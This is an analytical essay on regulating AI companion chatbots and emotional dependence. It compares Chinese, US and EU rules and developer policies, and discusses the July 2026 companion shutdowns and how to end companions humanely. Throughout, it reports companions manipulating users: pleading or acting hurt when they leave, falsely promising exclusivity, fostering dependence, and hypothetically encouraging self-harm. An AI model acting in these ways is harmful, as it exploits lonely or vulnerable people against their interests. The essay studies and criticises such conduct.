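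A reminder that the companion is a machine would probably do little for Mira, who already knows this but cannot cut down on using it. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Liu Xiaochun, who recommends such reminders for users who begin to confuse virtual connections with real relationships. The reminder about time is closer to what Mira needs.

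Article 19 requires a provider to stop promptly when a user asks to exit by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, and forbids it from keeping them there by continuing the interaction. If "goodbye" counts as such a request, the rule forbids the manipulative replies that De Freitas and colleagues found in their audit. This rule is the easiest to defend because it doesn't override the user's wishes.

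For older users, Article 15 requires providers to give guidance on healthy use, display safety risks prominently, respond promptly to questions and requests for help, and protect users' legal rights. These duties are based on the user's age. Wang Zhechen, a psychologist whom Xinhua also quotes, thinks children and older adults become attached more easily because AI is always available, patient and compliant. But Ruth may soon forget the guidance, and the article does not address who should decide for her when she can't. Article 6 also encourages companies to expand companionship for older people.

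### What changed from the draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published a draft of the Measures for comment in December. The final version is more lenient in some places and stricter in others.

| Matter | Draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inducing dependence | Banned as a design goal | Banned as a goal and as a practice |
| False promises | Banned if they seriously affect users' behaviour | No separate ban |
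| Detecting dependence | Providers must assess it and intervene in cases of addiction | Providers must remind users if they find signs of it |
| A user who talks of suicide | A person takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Two hours' use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Easy exit | Emotional companionship services only | All services covered |
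| Emergency contact at registration | Minors and older people | Everyone |
| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned | Allowed |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Banned |

If Mira's companion told her that she was its only one and she arranged her life around it, the company might have broken the draft rule against false promises. Under the final text, a regulator would have to show more, such as psychological manipulation that led her into an unreasonable decision and harmed her legal rights.

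The ban on imitating relatives would have stopped Ruth's device from speaking as her husband, though probably not from telling her that he was on his way. With the ban dropped, older people can talk to a simulation of someone they have lost, which some may want very much, but a company can also offer one to a widow who can't remember that it is a simulation. A rule based on mental capacity could have treated these two groups differently, but the draft grouped them by age.

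The draft would have required providers to monitor every user for dependence, which would have produced many false alarms because dependence is rare. The final version requires them to act on signs they find, but Article 10 still calls for them to be able to warn of excessive dependence, so they will need some way to detect it. The decision to drop the human takeover is easier to support. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user believed was private could make matters worse.

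Every user must now name a guardian or emergency contact. The provider must alert that person if the user's life is in danger or the user faces a serious financial loss. This precaution is sensible for most people but awkward for Daniel, who knows nobody nearby.

Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to twice that if someone's life or health is harmed. These fines are small for ByteDance, whose Doubao assistant had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026. Regulators' power to suspend a service matters far more, and the largest platforms closed their user-made personas around the July deadline. Larger services must also file safety assessments, which cover how long people use the service. But Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) points out that dependence is not a separate category in these assessments, although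 it is the main risk the Measures address.

### American state laws

American states have mostly regulated what a chatbot discloses about itself and how it responds to talk of suicide. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 chatbot laws signed in 15 states. The table compares three of them with an Illinois bill.

| | For adults | For minors | Can adults opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
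| California, SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Notice that it is an AI, if a reasonable person could be misled; suicide protocol | Notice in every case; break reminder every three hours; limits on sexual content | No |
| New York, Article 47 (in force since November 2025) | Notice at the start and every three hours; suicide protocol | Nothing extra | No |
| Washington, HB 2225 (in force from January 2027) | Notice every three hours; suicide protocol | Hourly notice; ban on manipulative engagement techniques | Not from the notice; the ban does not cover them |
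| Illinois, SB 3262 (a bill) | Ban on three manipulative or deceptive features; regular notice; suicide protocol | The same | Yes, from the ban and the notice |

None of these requirements would limit how long Daniel talks or what Mira may ask for. A user's right to know what they are talking to justifies the notices, and an immediate danger to life justifies the suicide protocols.

California came close to regulating dependence on chatbots in a bill whose changes are traced in Xin (2026). *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, compares Chinese and American rules. The bill's first version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of chatbot addiction to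 justify government intervention. Legislators removed the clause, along with a requirement for independent audits that industry groups had opposed.

The foundation was right that the evidence of addiction is thin. But a reward timed to keep a teenager online does nothing for the teenager, so little would be lost by banning it before anyone proves that it is addictive. A limit on hours needs better evidence because it takes away something users value.

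The US Constitution's protection of free speech is a further obstacle. Xin notes that American courts have treated computer code as speech and protected platforms' choices about which content to show. They have not settled whether a companion's replies count as speech. *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are we still rational persons?") (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and let product-defect claims go ahead. The companies settled in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling.

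Washington's law bans manipulation, including reward loops and messages in which a chatbot acts abandoned, but only for minors. The rationale is that young people are less able to resist. That is reasonable, but adults in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues also stayed longer when a companion protested at their leaving. If Mira's companion pleads with her at midnight, she has no claim under the ban. Just Security found no American statute that bars companies from inducing dependence in adults, and argues that the federal government should treat dependence as a risk at every age.

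The Illinois bill *Companion Artificial Intelligence Protection Act* (SB 3262) would ban three features unless an adult user specifically configured the product to have them. The first is giving rewards or affirmations on an unpredictable schedule meant to maximise the time people spend on the product. The second is showing unprompted distress, loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave, cut down their use or delete their account. The third is seriously misrepresenting what the product is, including denying that it is an AI.

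Under the bill, a woman who enjoys romantic drama could ask for a companion that acts hurt when she logs off, and the company would still have to follow her wish. This would reverse the usual default, because nobody would get such a companion without asking. The bill therefore answers the objection that such rules are paternalistic better than a flat ban would, and it does more about exploitation than a notice would.

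It has weaknesses too. It sets no waiting period, so Mira could turn on the pleading when she is most attached, and it doesn't stop the companion from suggesting that she do so. An adult could also set a companion to deny being an AI, which makes sense in role-play but could mislead someone who later forgets choosing that setting. The bill also presumes that any AI application that remembers past conversations with a user is a companion, which would cover many general-purpose assistants.

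The bill has not become law. Its sponsor introduced it in February 2026, and Legilist's *SB 3262* (2026) shows it still in a Senate committee at its last recorded action, on 22 May. Gluck and Fryc do not list it among the bills that have passed at least one chamber.

### Whether loneliness counts in the European Union

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act seems at first to fit Daniel's case. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" with the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It makes no exception for adults who consent.

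Ruth qualifies as vulnerable through both her age and her dementia. Daniel's case is less clear. His isolation looks like a social situation. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese study of the Measures, Dong and Wang (2026) read the European rule broadly, as covering people who are psychologically fragile because of their social position or lack of resources. But the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude loneliness as such, because anyone can be lonely and so it is not specific to a person's social or economic position. The Commission accepts that exploiting loneliness may instead breach Article 5(1)(a), which prohibits manipulative and deceptive techniques whoever the victim is.

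That reasoning is not entirely convincing, because anyone can also grow old or become disabled. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may disagree. A lonely person may still qualify on other grounds, such as long-term poverty, so two equally lonely people could have different protection.

The requirement of significant harm is probably the bigger obstacle. No study has shown that ordinary companion use causes lasting harm, and keeping a user chatting for an extra minute and a half after a goodbye would hardly qualify. A regulator would have a stronger case against a companion that threatened suicide when its user tried to leave, or one that talked a confused man into spending his savings. The article therefore gives little protection against a product that makes very many people's lives slightly worse.

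### Two pictures of the user

Xin argues that the Chinese and American rules rest on different ideas of the person they protect. In Xin's reading, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and leave adults to decide how close to get to it and to live with the result. The state requires fair procedure, mainly disclosure, and steps in only when someone's life is at risk. The Chinese rules treat the user as vulnerable and as part of a network of family and social ties, so designers must build certain values into the product and the state must protect those ties as well as the individual.

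The two systems also enforce their rules differently. Singer and Sheehan describe the Chinese model as prescriptive and led by the regulator, whereas California relies on transparency and the threat of lawsuits. A Californian who suffers an actual injury from a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Mira would struggle to sue, because the law gives adults few rights. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

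Xin and colleagues criticise the American approach because a notice helps only if the user can act on it, and a companion that learns someone's weak points over months may wear down the judgement they need to do so. They would replace one-off disclosure with safeguards that run throughout the relationship, including "protective friction", small obstacles that give people a chance to stop and think. This fits Mira's case, since more disclosure would not solve her problem.

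Their evidence for a general loss of judgement is weaker. They rely heavily on the complaints in two lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, which contain one side's allegations about extreme cases. They also use the same Chinese term for the "reasonable person" of California's law and the rational person of economic theory. The legal standard only determines when a company must give notice, and a legislator could adopt it without believing that lonely people choose rationally.

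Dong and Wang first object that the Chinese approach leaves "emotional interaction" too vague. It is unclear whether the Measures cover a general-purpose assistant that consoles someone after a bad day. Singer and Sheehan describe a test proposed by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system recognises the user's emotions, it changes its replies in response to them, and it answers in a structured, empathetic style. Regulators could apply this test to a single conversation without classifying the whole product, but a good assistant might then move in and out of regulation several times in an evening.

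Dong and Wang's second objection is that the Measures classify vulnerable people by age alone. A mentally sharp woman of 75 gets the warnings for older users, but a man of 50 with early dementia does not, and neither does Mira. Dong and Wang propose adding mental condition as a criterion and testing users before they can use the most immersive features, much as banks must check whether an investment suits a customer. Companies would repeat the test as users changed, and users could appeal to a human reviewer.

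Dong and Wang are right about the problem, but their solution could do more harm than the gap it fills. A company would have to collect sensitive information about people's mental health. They also recommend that people with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems should need a named contact's agreement before using a companion. They say this contact would only advise and would not control access, but their draft clause requires the contact's consent. A competent woman with depression would then need someone's permission to talk to an app. Capacity law in England and Wales avoids this because its test is whether she can make the particular decision.

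Xin acknowledges a deeper difficulty with the Chinese approach, which is that people's values conflict and regulators have yet to find the right balance between protection and autonomy. Article 10 is based on the assumption that replacing social interaction is a bad aim for a product. That is probably true for most people, but someone who has thought about it and prefers solitude might want such a product, and the rule doesn't let any adult ask a company for one.

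The columnist Zhang (2026) argues in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* that policymakers are addressing misuse superficially when they should look for ways to support people who seek comfort. The American laws have the same limitation, since none of them helps Daniel find a friend. Just Security adds that smaller Chinese apps kept running after the big platforms acted, so users may move to companies that regulators watch less closely.

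### What developers tell their models

Developers' own rules affect more conversations than most of these laws, because most people who use AI for company use general-purpose models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude distinguishes good reliance from bad by whether the person "would endorse" it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while helping them find other support in their life. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted person who cares about them, because they benefit, not because they feel compelled.

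Under this standard, what users would want on reflection limits how far Claude follows what they want now. Adults can partly opt out by telling Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, unless there are signs of risk. But Claude usually has to guess what users would want on reflection from what they say in the conversation. This is easier with Mira, who has tried to cut down, than with Daniel, who has given no sign that he wants to.

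OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, has included a section on respecting real-world ties since October 2025. Under it, the assistant should support users' connections to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself. OpenAI gave this section its highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies that build on the model can switch it off.

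Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents would differ if Mira, after long reflection, still wanted the companion as her only close relationship. Anthropic's test of reliance is closer to a test of her preferences, and she seems to pass it, although under the constitution Claude should also weigh people's long-term flourishing. OpenAI's rule works like a duty of the assistant's role. It gives her settled approval much less weight, because the assistant should not encourage her isolation whatever she thinks of it.

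Companion companies have less reason to adopt either rule, and their policies concentrate on minors. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. Maoxiang, the ByteDance companion app to which Doubao sent users who lost their personas, reportedly has an anti-addiction system. Just Security compared this with the app's privacy policy of 15 July 2026, which says the company "may" verify users' ages. Minor mode is optional unless users identify themselves as under age. It limits them to four characters, all tutors, but teenagers can avoid this restriction by claiming to be adults.

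### How models measure up

Few tests of whether models follow such rules have been published, and most come from the developers. In its October 2025 report on sensitive conversations, OpenAI defined the problem as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, its automated graders judged that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and ChatGPT answers warmly that it is there to add to what people give them, not to replace it. ChatGPT steers the user gently, without ending the conversation, but its answer might sound hollow to Daniel, who has no such people in his life.

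In a 2025 study of how people use Claude for support and companionship, Anthropic found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, typically for safety reasons, such as to avoid supporting dangerous dieting. That figure could reflect either respect for users or too much willingness to please them.

The same year, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face independently tested models with INTIMA, a set of 368 prompts based on what companion users write. They scored whether each reply reinforced companionship, maintained a boundary or did neither. All four models (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude 4) reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. Those models are now old, and a warm reply to one lonely message is not necessarily a fault. A test of single replies also can't show whether a model detects that someone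 has come back every night for a month, which is when OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules would matter most to Mira.

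## Ways of declining, and the harm of taking a companion away

A developer who decides that Mira's companion should not always follow her wishes must choose what to do instead. From least to most intrusive, the main options are to drop tactics that prolong use, make the companion less relationship-seeking, show reminders, encourage human contact, decline exclusivity, limit time, alert a carer and end the service. The more intrusive the option, the more Mira loses if the developer has misjudged her. Researchers know most about the effects of ending the service, because companies have already closed or changed many companions.

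### Responses that leave the conversation open

Users lose almost nothing they would want to keep when a companion drops the tactics that prolong use. The experiment by De Freitas and colleagues showed that a neutral goodbye lets people leave, but it did not show whether it makes anyone less dependent over months. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends that companions let conversations end naturally and show no jealousy or neediness when users leave. Messages sent between conversations should avoid jealousy and neediness too. The Economic Observer's *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on companion apps, describes products that message users after a few days' absence to ask whether they have found someone else.

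A less relationship-seeking manner has a greater drawback, because warmth is part of what relieves loneliness. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so making a gushing companion slightly less warm might make people more attached to it. The trial also didn't test how people react to a change, because the AI's manner stayed the same throughout. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion before an update made it distant. The user knew it wasn't human but felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and stopped using it. This is a single case, but it suggests that a cooler manner is safer for new users than for people like Mira.

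Reminders barely inconvenience anyone, but they may not achieve much. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (*Safety Nudges*, 2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension for two weeks. A second AI model checked each exchange for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery and claims to have human feelings, and flagged any it found. Nearly all the participants said they had become more aware of the risks, but this did not necessarily change their behaviour.

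Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding people a companion is not human may worsen the distress of those who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful, researchers say*. The radio station WUWM reports that they also think reminders may encourage people to disclose intimate things, which lack the legal protection of a talk with a doctor. Their paper is an opinion piece rather than a trial, and they accept that well-timed reminders can help. Telling Daniel that it is one in the morning would avoid most of this risk, because it doesn't tell him that his only company is unreal.

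The best evidence for encouraging human contact is the trial with first-semester students, in which texting a fellow student reduced loneliness and chatting with an AI friend did not. But the researchers gave each student somebody to text. Daniel has nobody to call, so suggesting a nearby club that meets on Thursday would be closer to what the trial tested, though we don't know how many users would go.

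### Refusals, limits and alerts

How much it hurts Mira to learn that she isn't the companion's only user depends on what it told her before. Knox and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that people expect some exclusivity from close relationships and may feel betrayed when they learn that a companion has many at once. If they are right, Mira will be disappointed if the companion declines to promise exclusivity the first time she asks, but if it promises this for a year and then stops, she will lose something she thought she had. The developer should therefore have the companion decline early and explain why.

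Time limits take away the company itself. Character.AI first limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day and later banned them from open-ended chats. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that several users described the ban as "absolute hell", but it still calls the ban much needed. The users' distress does not show whether they were better or worse off six months later. The closest evidence comes from gamblers who excluded themselves from gambling, but unlike Character.AI's users, they had asked for the limit.

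Companies impose many limits for reasons other than protecting users. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases in which a company changed or ended a companion that people were already using. In seven, the company reduced how much people could talk or how much of their history they could keep, and in five of these it had commercial reasons. A limit doesn't protect users if they can pay to remove it. On ByteDance's companion app Maoxiang, for example, one user ran out of "energy" after 15 to 20 minutes and could wait, watch an advertisement or pay 25 yuan a month, the Economic Observer reports.

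Alerting a carer takes away some of the user's privacy, and perhaps the relief of confiding without anyone else finding out. For Daniel, a message to a relative about his evenings would be worse than a time limit. A time limit would be worse for Ruth, because she could not understand why her device had stopped talking, whereas a note to her daughter might bring her a visit. The ranking is therefore only a rough guide, and a developer has to consider who the user is.

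### The Chinese closures of July 2026

China's Interim Measures did not ban companions for adults, and they exempted tutors and work assistants that involve no continuing emotional interaction. But the largest platforms closed all the "agents" on their main apps, which were chatbots that users had given a name, a character and a way of speaking. These included language tutors as well as boyfriends.

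Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that Tencent removed the feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June. On 3 July ByteDance's Doubao announced that its agents would go offline on the 15th, the day the Measures took effect. This gave users 12 days' notice, though the companies had known the final rules for 12 weeks. On 4 July Alibaba's Qwen announced that it would disable humanlike and user-made agents on 10 July and the rest by the 15th.

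Doubao attributed the closure to "product adjustment". Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, quote an industry observer who thought the companies were also cutting spending on a business with limited commercial prospects. A ByteDance employee told the Economic Observer that the Measures were the direct cause. Users had turned even speaking-practice tutors into romantic partners, and the company could not review so many varied agents, so closing them all was the cheapest way to avoid the risk. But MiniMax, whose companion app Xingye had about 300,000 daily users in May, told the newspaper that it had a compliance plan and expected no major changes. The rules gave companies a strong reason to withdraw, but they chose to close everything and to tell users so late.

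Doubao's users could look at their old conversations until 15 October and recreate their characters on Maoxiang, but they could not transfer the characters' memories of those conversations. The company suggested taking screenshots or sharing text, and offered no way to export everything at once. One user expected to have to select tens of thousands of messages by hand. Qwen's users lost their agents' settings and their past conversations.

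Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). She never got to say goodbye, cried for days and compared the loss to parents forcing a couple apart. Other users flooded companies with complaints, uninstalled the apps in protest or urged each other to call the authorities. Some uploaded their chat histories to other apps to recreate their partners.

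Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman named Chen who remained attached to her AI companion after it closed. She had built the Doubao agent from her ex-boyfriend's history and recordings of his voice, and they had exchanged more than 35,000 messages. It had become an addiction that made her cling to the past, so she might seem to be someone the rules were meant to help. When the agent closed, she grieved, joined a group campaigning for users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy of him elsewhere. None of the replacements felt the same, and she would gladly pay to have the original back.

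爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* ("When an AI companion company dies", 2026) explains why the copies disappoint. A character's personality comes partly from the user's description of it, but also from the underlying model, the system that selects old memories and the safety rules. A new app changes most of these, and the saved conversations cannot determine what the character will say next. Users who rebuilt their characters found that the voice, the way of reasoning and the memory were different.

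There appear to be no figures on how many users moved, where they went or how they felt some months later. The reports come from people who were willing to talk to journalists, and probably leave out those who deleted the app without much distress. Some users may have slept better after the closures. Regulators could have found out by asking the platforms to survey users before and after.

### Evidence from earlier disruptions

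Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 without announcing it first, and users called their companions "cold" and "lobotomized". In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, a model that some users considered a friend. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Neither company had shut down its service, but users mourned in both cases because they had lost a particular way of relating to a particular companion.

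Do and colleagues tried to measure such reactions across companies. For 19 of their 30 cases, they analysed more than seven million posts and comments from Reddit communities devoted to the products, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Software classified each post by whether it expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. In simplified form, their model of the daily level *y* of each was

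*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* + *D*(θ + ψ*t*)

Here *a* is the usual level, *t* is the number of days from the change, *b* is the trend before the change, and *c* adjusts for what was happening in Reddit communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. *D* is 0 before the change and 1 after it, so θ is the sudden jump and ψ is the change in trend afterwards.

The table shows the jumps as changes in the odds that a post expressed each feeling. The second column covers a change of average risk. The third shows how much larger the jump was when the change removed or heavily restricted something that sustained the relationship. The fourth shows how much larger it was when the company gave no practical help, such as exports or temporary access to the old version. A dash means the researchers did not retain an effect.

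| Expression | Average change | Extra if it interrupted the relationship | Extra without practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | – |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | +45.6% | – |
| Loneliness | – | +35.2% | +49.2% |
| Depression | – | +9.7% | +7.7% |

Several of these effects faded within the two weeks. Poor communication made no detectable difference at first, but depression then rose faster among users who had received no adequate warning. In 20 of the 30 cases, companies gave no adequate warning, and in 22 they gave no practical help.

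The figures describe what communities wrote, not how many individuals became ill. A classifier that relies on words and short phrases might also mistake a post mourning a companion's "death" for one about suicide. The average jump for suicidal thoughts could plausibly have been zero. Apart from complete losses of access, the researchers included only changes that had provoked documented complaints, so the average for all product changes is probably smaller. The cases end in May 2026, before the Chinese closures. Even so, the results are good evidence that a technically small change can hurt people, and moderate evidence that practical help reduces the hurt.

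### What a company owes when it ends a companion

Dependence is a reason to limit how much Mira uses her companion, and also a reason not to take it away abruptly. Doctors face a similar problem with patients who have taken benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, for years. They may think the drug is doing harm and still reduce the dose slowly, because stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Losing a companion isn't known to have a comparable physical effect, but in both cases someone has to weigh the harm of stopping separately from the harm of continuing.

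Users' grief is evidence that losing a companion hurts them, but it doesn't settle whether the companion was good for them, because people grieve for bad relationships as well as good ones. Li's tears therefore can't be cited as proof, either by a legislator arguing that her companion was harmful or by a company arguing that it was valuable.

In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when they were warned that an immersive AI interaction was ending than when it stopped suddenly, especially if they were strongly attached. The companion app Soulmate gave users about a week's notice before it closed in 2023. The communication researcher Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 of them around that time. Some distanced themselves in advance, some explained to their companion what was coming, and one staged a last scene in which the two held hands on a sofa until the servers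 shut down, as 爱范儿 recounts.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts about such endings in five Reddit communities and found more closure among users who had ended the relationship themselves. Those who thought the change was reversible got stuck trying to fix it. People who choose to leave were probably more ready to go already, but a firm end date, with freedom to say goodbye at any point before it, would give everyone some of the same control. The companion must not plead with the user to stay during the weeks before that date.

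**Tapering.** Mira could reduce her use by one evening a week, at a pace she sets. No trial has tested this with companions. A company that tries it should reduce the hours without changing the companion's manner, since a companion that grew colder each day would feel like rejection, as the update did. Designers can also plan an ending from the start. Poonsiriwong and colleagues sketch a companion, shaped like a small cloud, with a lifespan the user knows from the beginning. Knox and colleagues point to some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, which grew up, found a partner and left without dying.

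Companies should let users export everything in one step, including the character's settings in a form another service can use. This will not preserve the relationship, and rereading old messages may keep some people from moving on. Users should still decide for themselves whether to keep the files, which contain their own words.

**Continued service.** A company that fostered dependence may owe more than this, but that is harder to settle. If Mira's companion told her for a year that it would always be there, and the company profited when she believed it, then on Goodin's account the company has a special duty to her because she relies on it. But a duty to provide the companion forever would oblige the company to prolong a dependence it should never have encouraged. It would also let companies resist every safety rule by pointing to the users they had made dependent.

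The more reasonable duty is to pay for a decent transition. For a company that can afford it, that might mean keeping the service open to existing users for several months, without taking new customers, using manipulative features or raising the price. If a companion is encouraging someone to kill themselves, the company must stop that at once, and should make sure a person is there to help the user when it does. Regulators can also make transitions easier. China could have let existing adult users keep their agents for a few months under the new safety rules, while barring companies from creating more.

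A bankrupt company may be unable to pay for any of this. Character.AI, which was losing $8–9 million a month, filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warned users that the platform would close if no suitable buyer appeared, and told them how to export their data. On 2 December the company announced a buyer, Smirks and Pangs, which had bid over $32 million and intended to keep the service running. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will transfer with the platform, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December.

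For an attached user, a sale is far better than a shutdown, but it also hands her most intimate conversations to a company she never chose. She should be able to delete them before the sale closes. In case nobody buys, Knox and colleagues suggest insurance that would keep the servers running, or a contractual duty to release the code. When its funding collapsed, Embodied, which made the children's robot Moxie, voluntarily released software meant to preserve the robot's basic functions.

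### Do strict providers drive users to worse ones?

Companies often object that users they refuse will go somewhere less careful, and this is partly true. Chen paid for a replacement on another platform, and many Chinese developers now build companions for overseas markets, often with sexual content they could not offer at home. But one Doubao user who tried Maoxiang found it less immersive, disliked the advertisements and gave up on it. High computing costs and reluctant customers, as well as the rules, were pushing developers abroad.

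A few users moving to harmful apps is not enough to support the objection. Suppose that strictness improves life by 1 for each user who stays or quits and worsens it by 3 for each user who moves to a harmful app. Strictness then does more harm than good only if over a quarter of users move. These numbers are invented, and the Chinese reports contain no real ones.

The objection also applies much more to some responses than to others. Many users would leave an app that deleted their AI partner, but hardly any would leave because it stopped pressuring them to stay. The objection is therefore a fair argument against abrupt closures but a weak one for keeping manipulative goodbyes. It is even weaker when a rule applies to every provider. Such a rule would have to cover general-purpose assistants, because someone who loses a companion can confide in an ordinary chatbot instead. *Stumbling Into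 AI Emotional Dependence* also argues for including these assistants, but on other grounds.

### Replies to Daniel, Mira and Ruth

When Daniel asks for another hour, his companion should say yes. It can mention the time if it is late, and let him go without protest when he wants to stop. On another evening it could ask once whether he would like help finding something to do in the city, and drop the subject if he says no. His need may be temporary. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told ABC News that AI had helped when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. She never became very attached to it.

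Mira's companion should decline to promise that she is its only one, and do so as warmly as it spoke the day before. It could tell her, "I can't promise that, because the model behind me talks to many people. But nobody else has had these conversations with you." It should then ask what made her worry tonight. Since she has tried to cut down, it can also offer to hold her to a limit she sets. If its maker decides to shut it down, the maker should tell her months ahead and let her choose the day she says goodbye.

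When Ruth asks about her husband, her device should respond to how much she misses him. If her daughter or whoever has legal authority has agreed, it should also tell the staff that she asks mostly at dusk, so that somebody can sit with her then. If the care home stops paying for the device, the staff should withdraw it gradually. They could bring in the music, the photographs or the extra visits first, and watch how she does on evenings without the device before they take it away.
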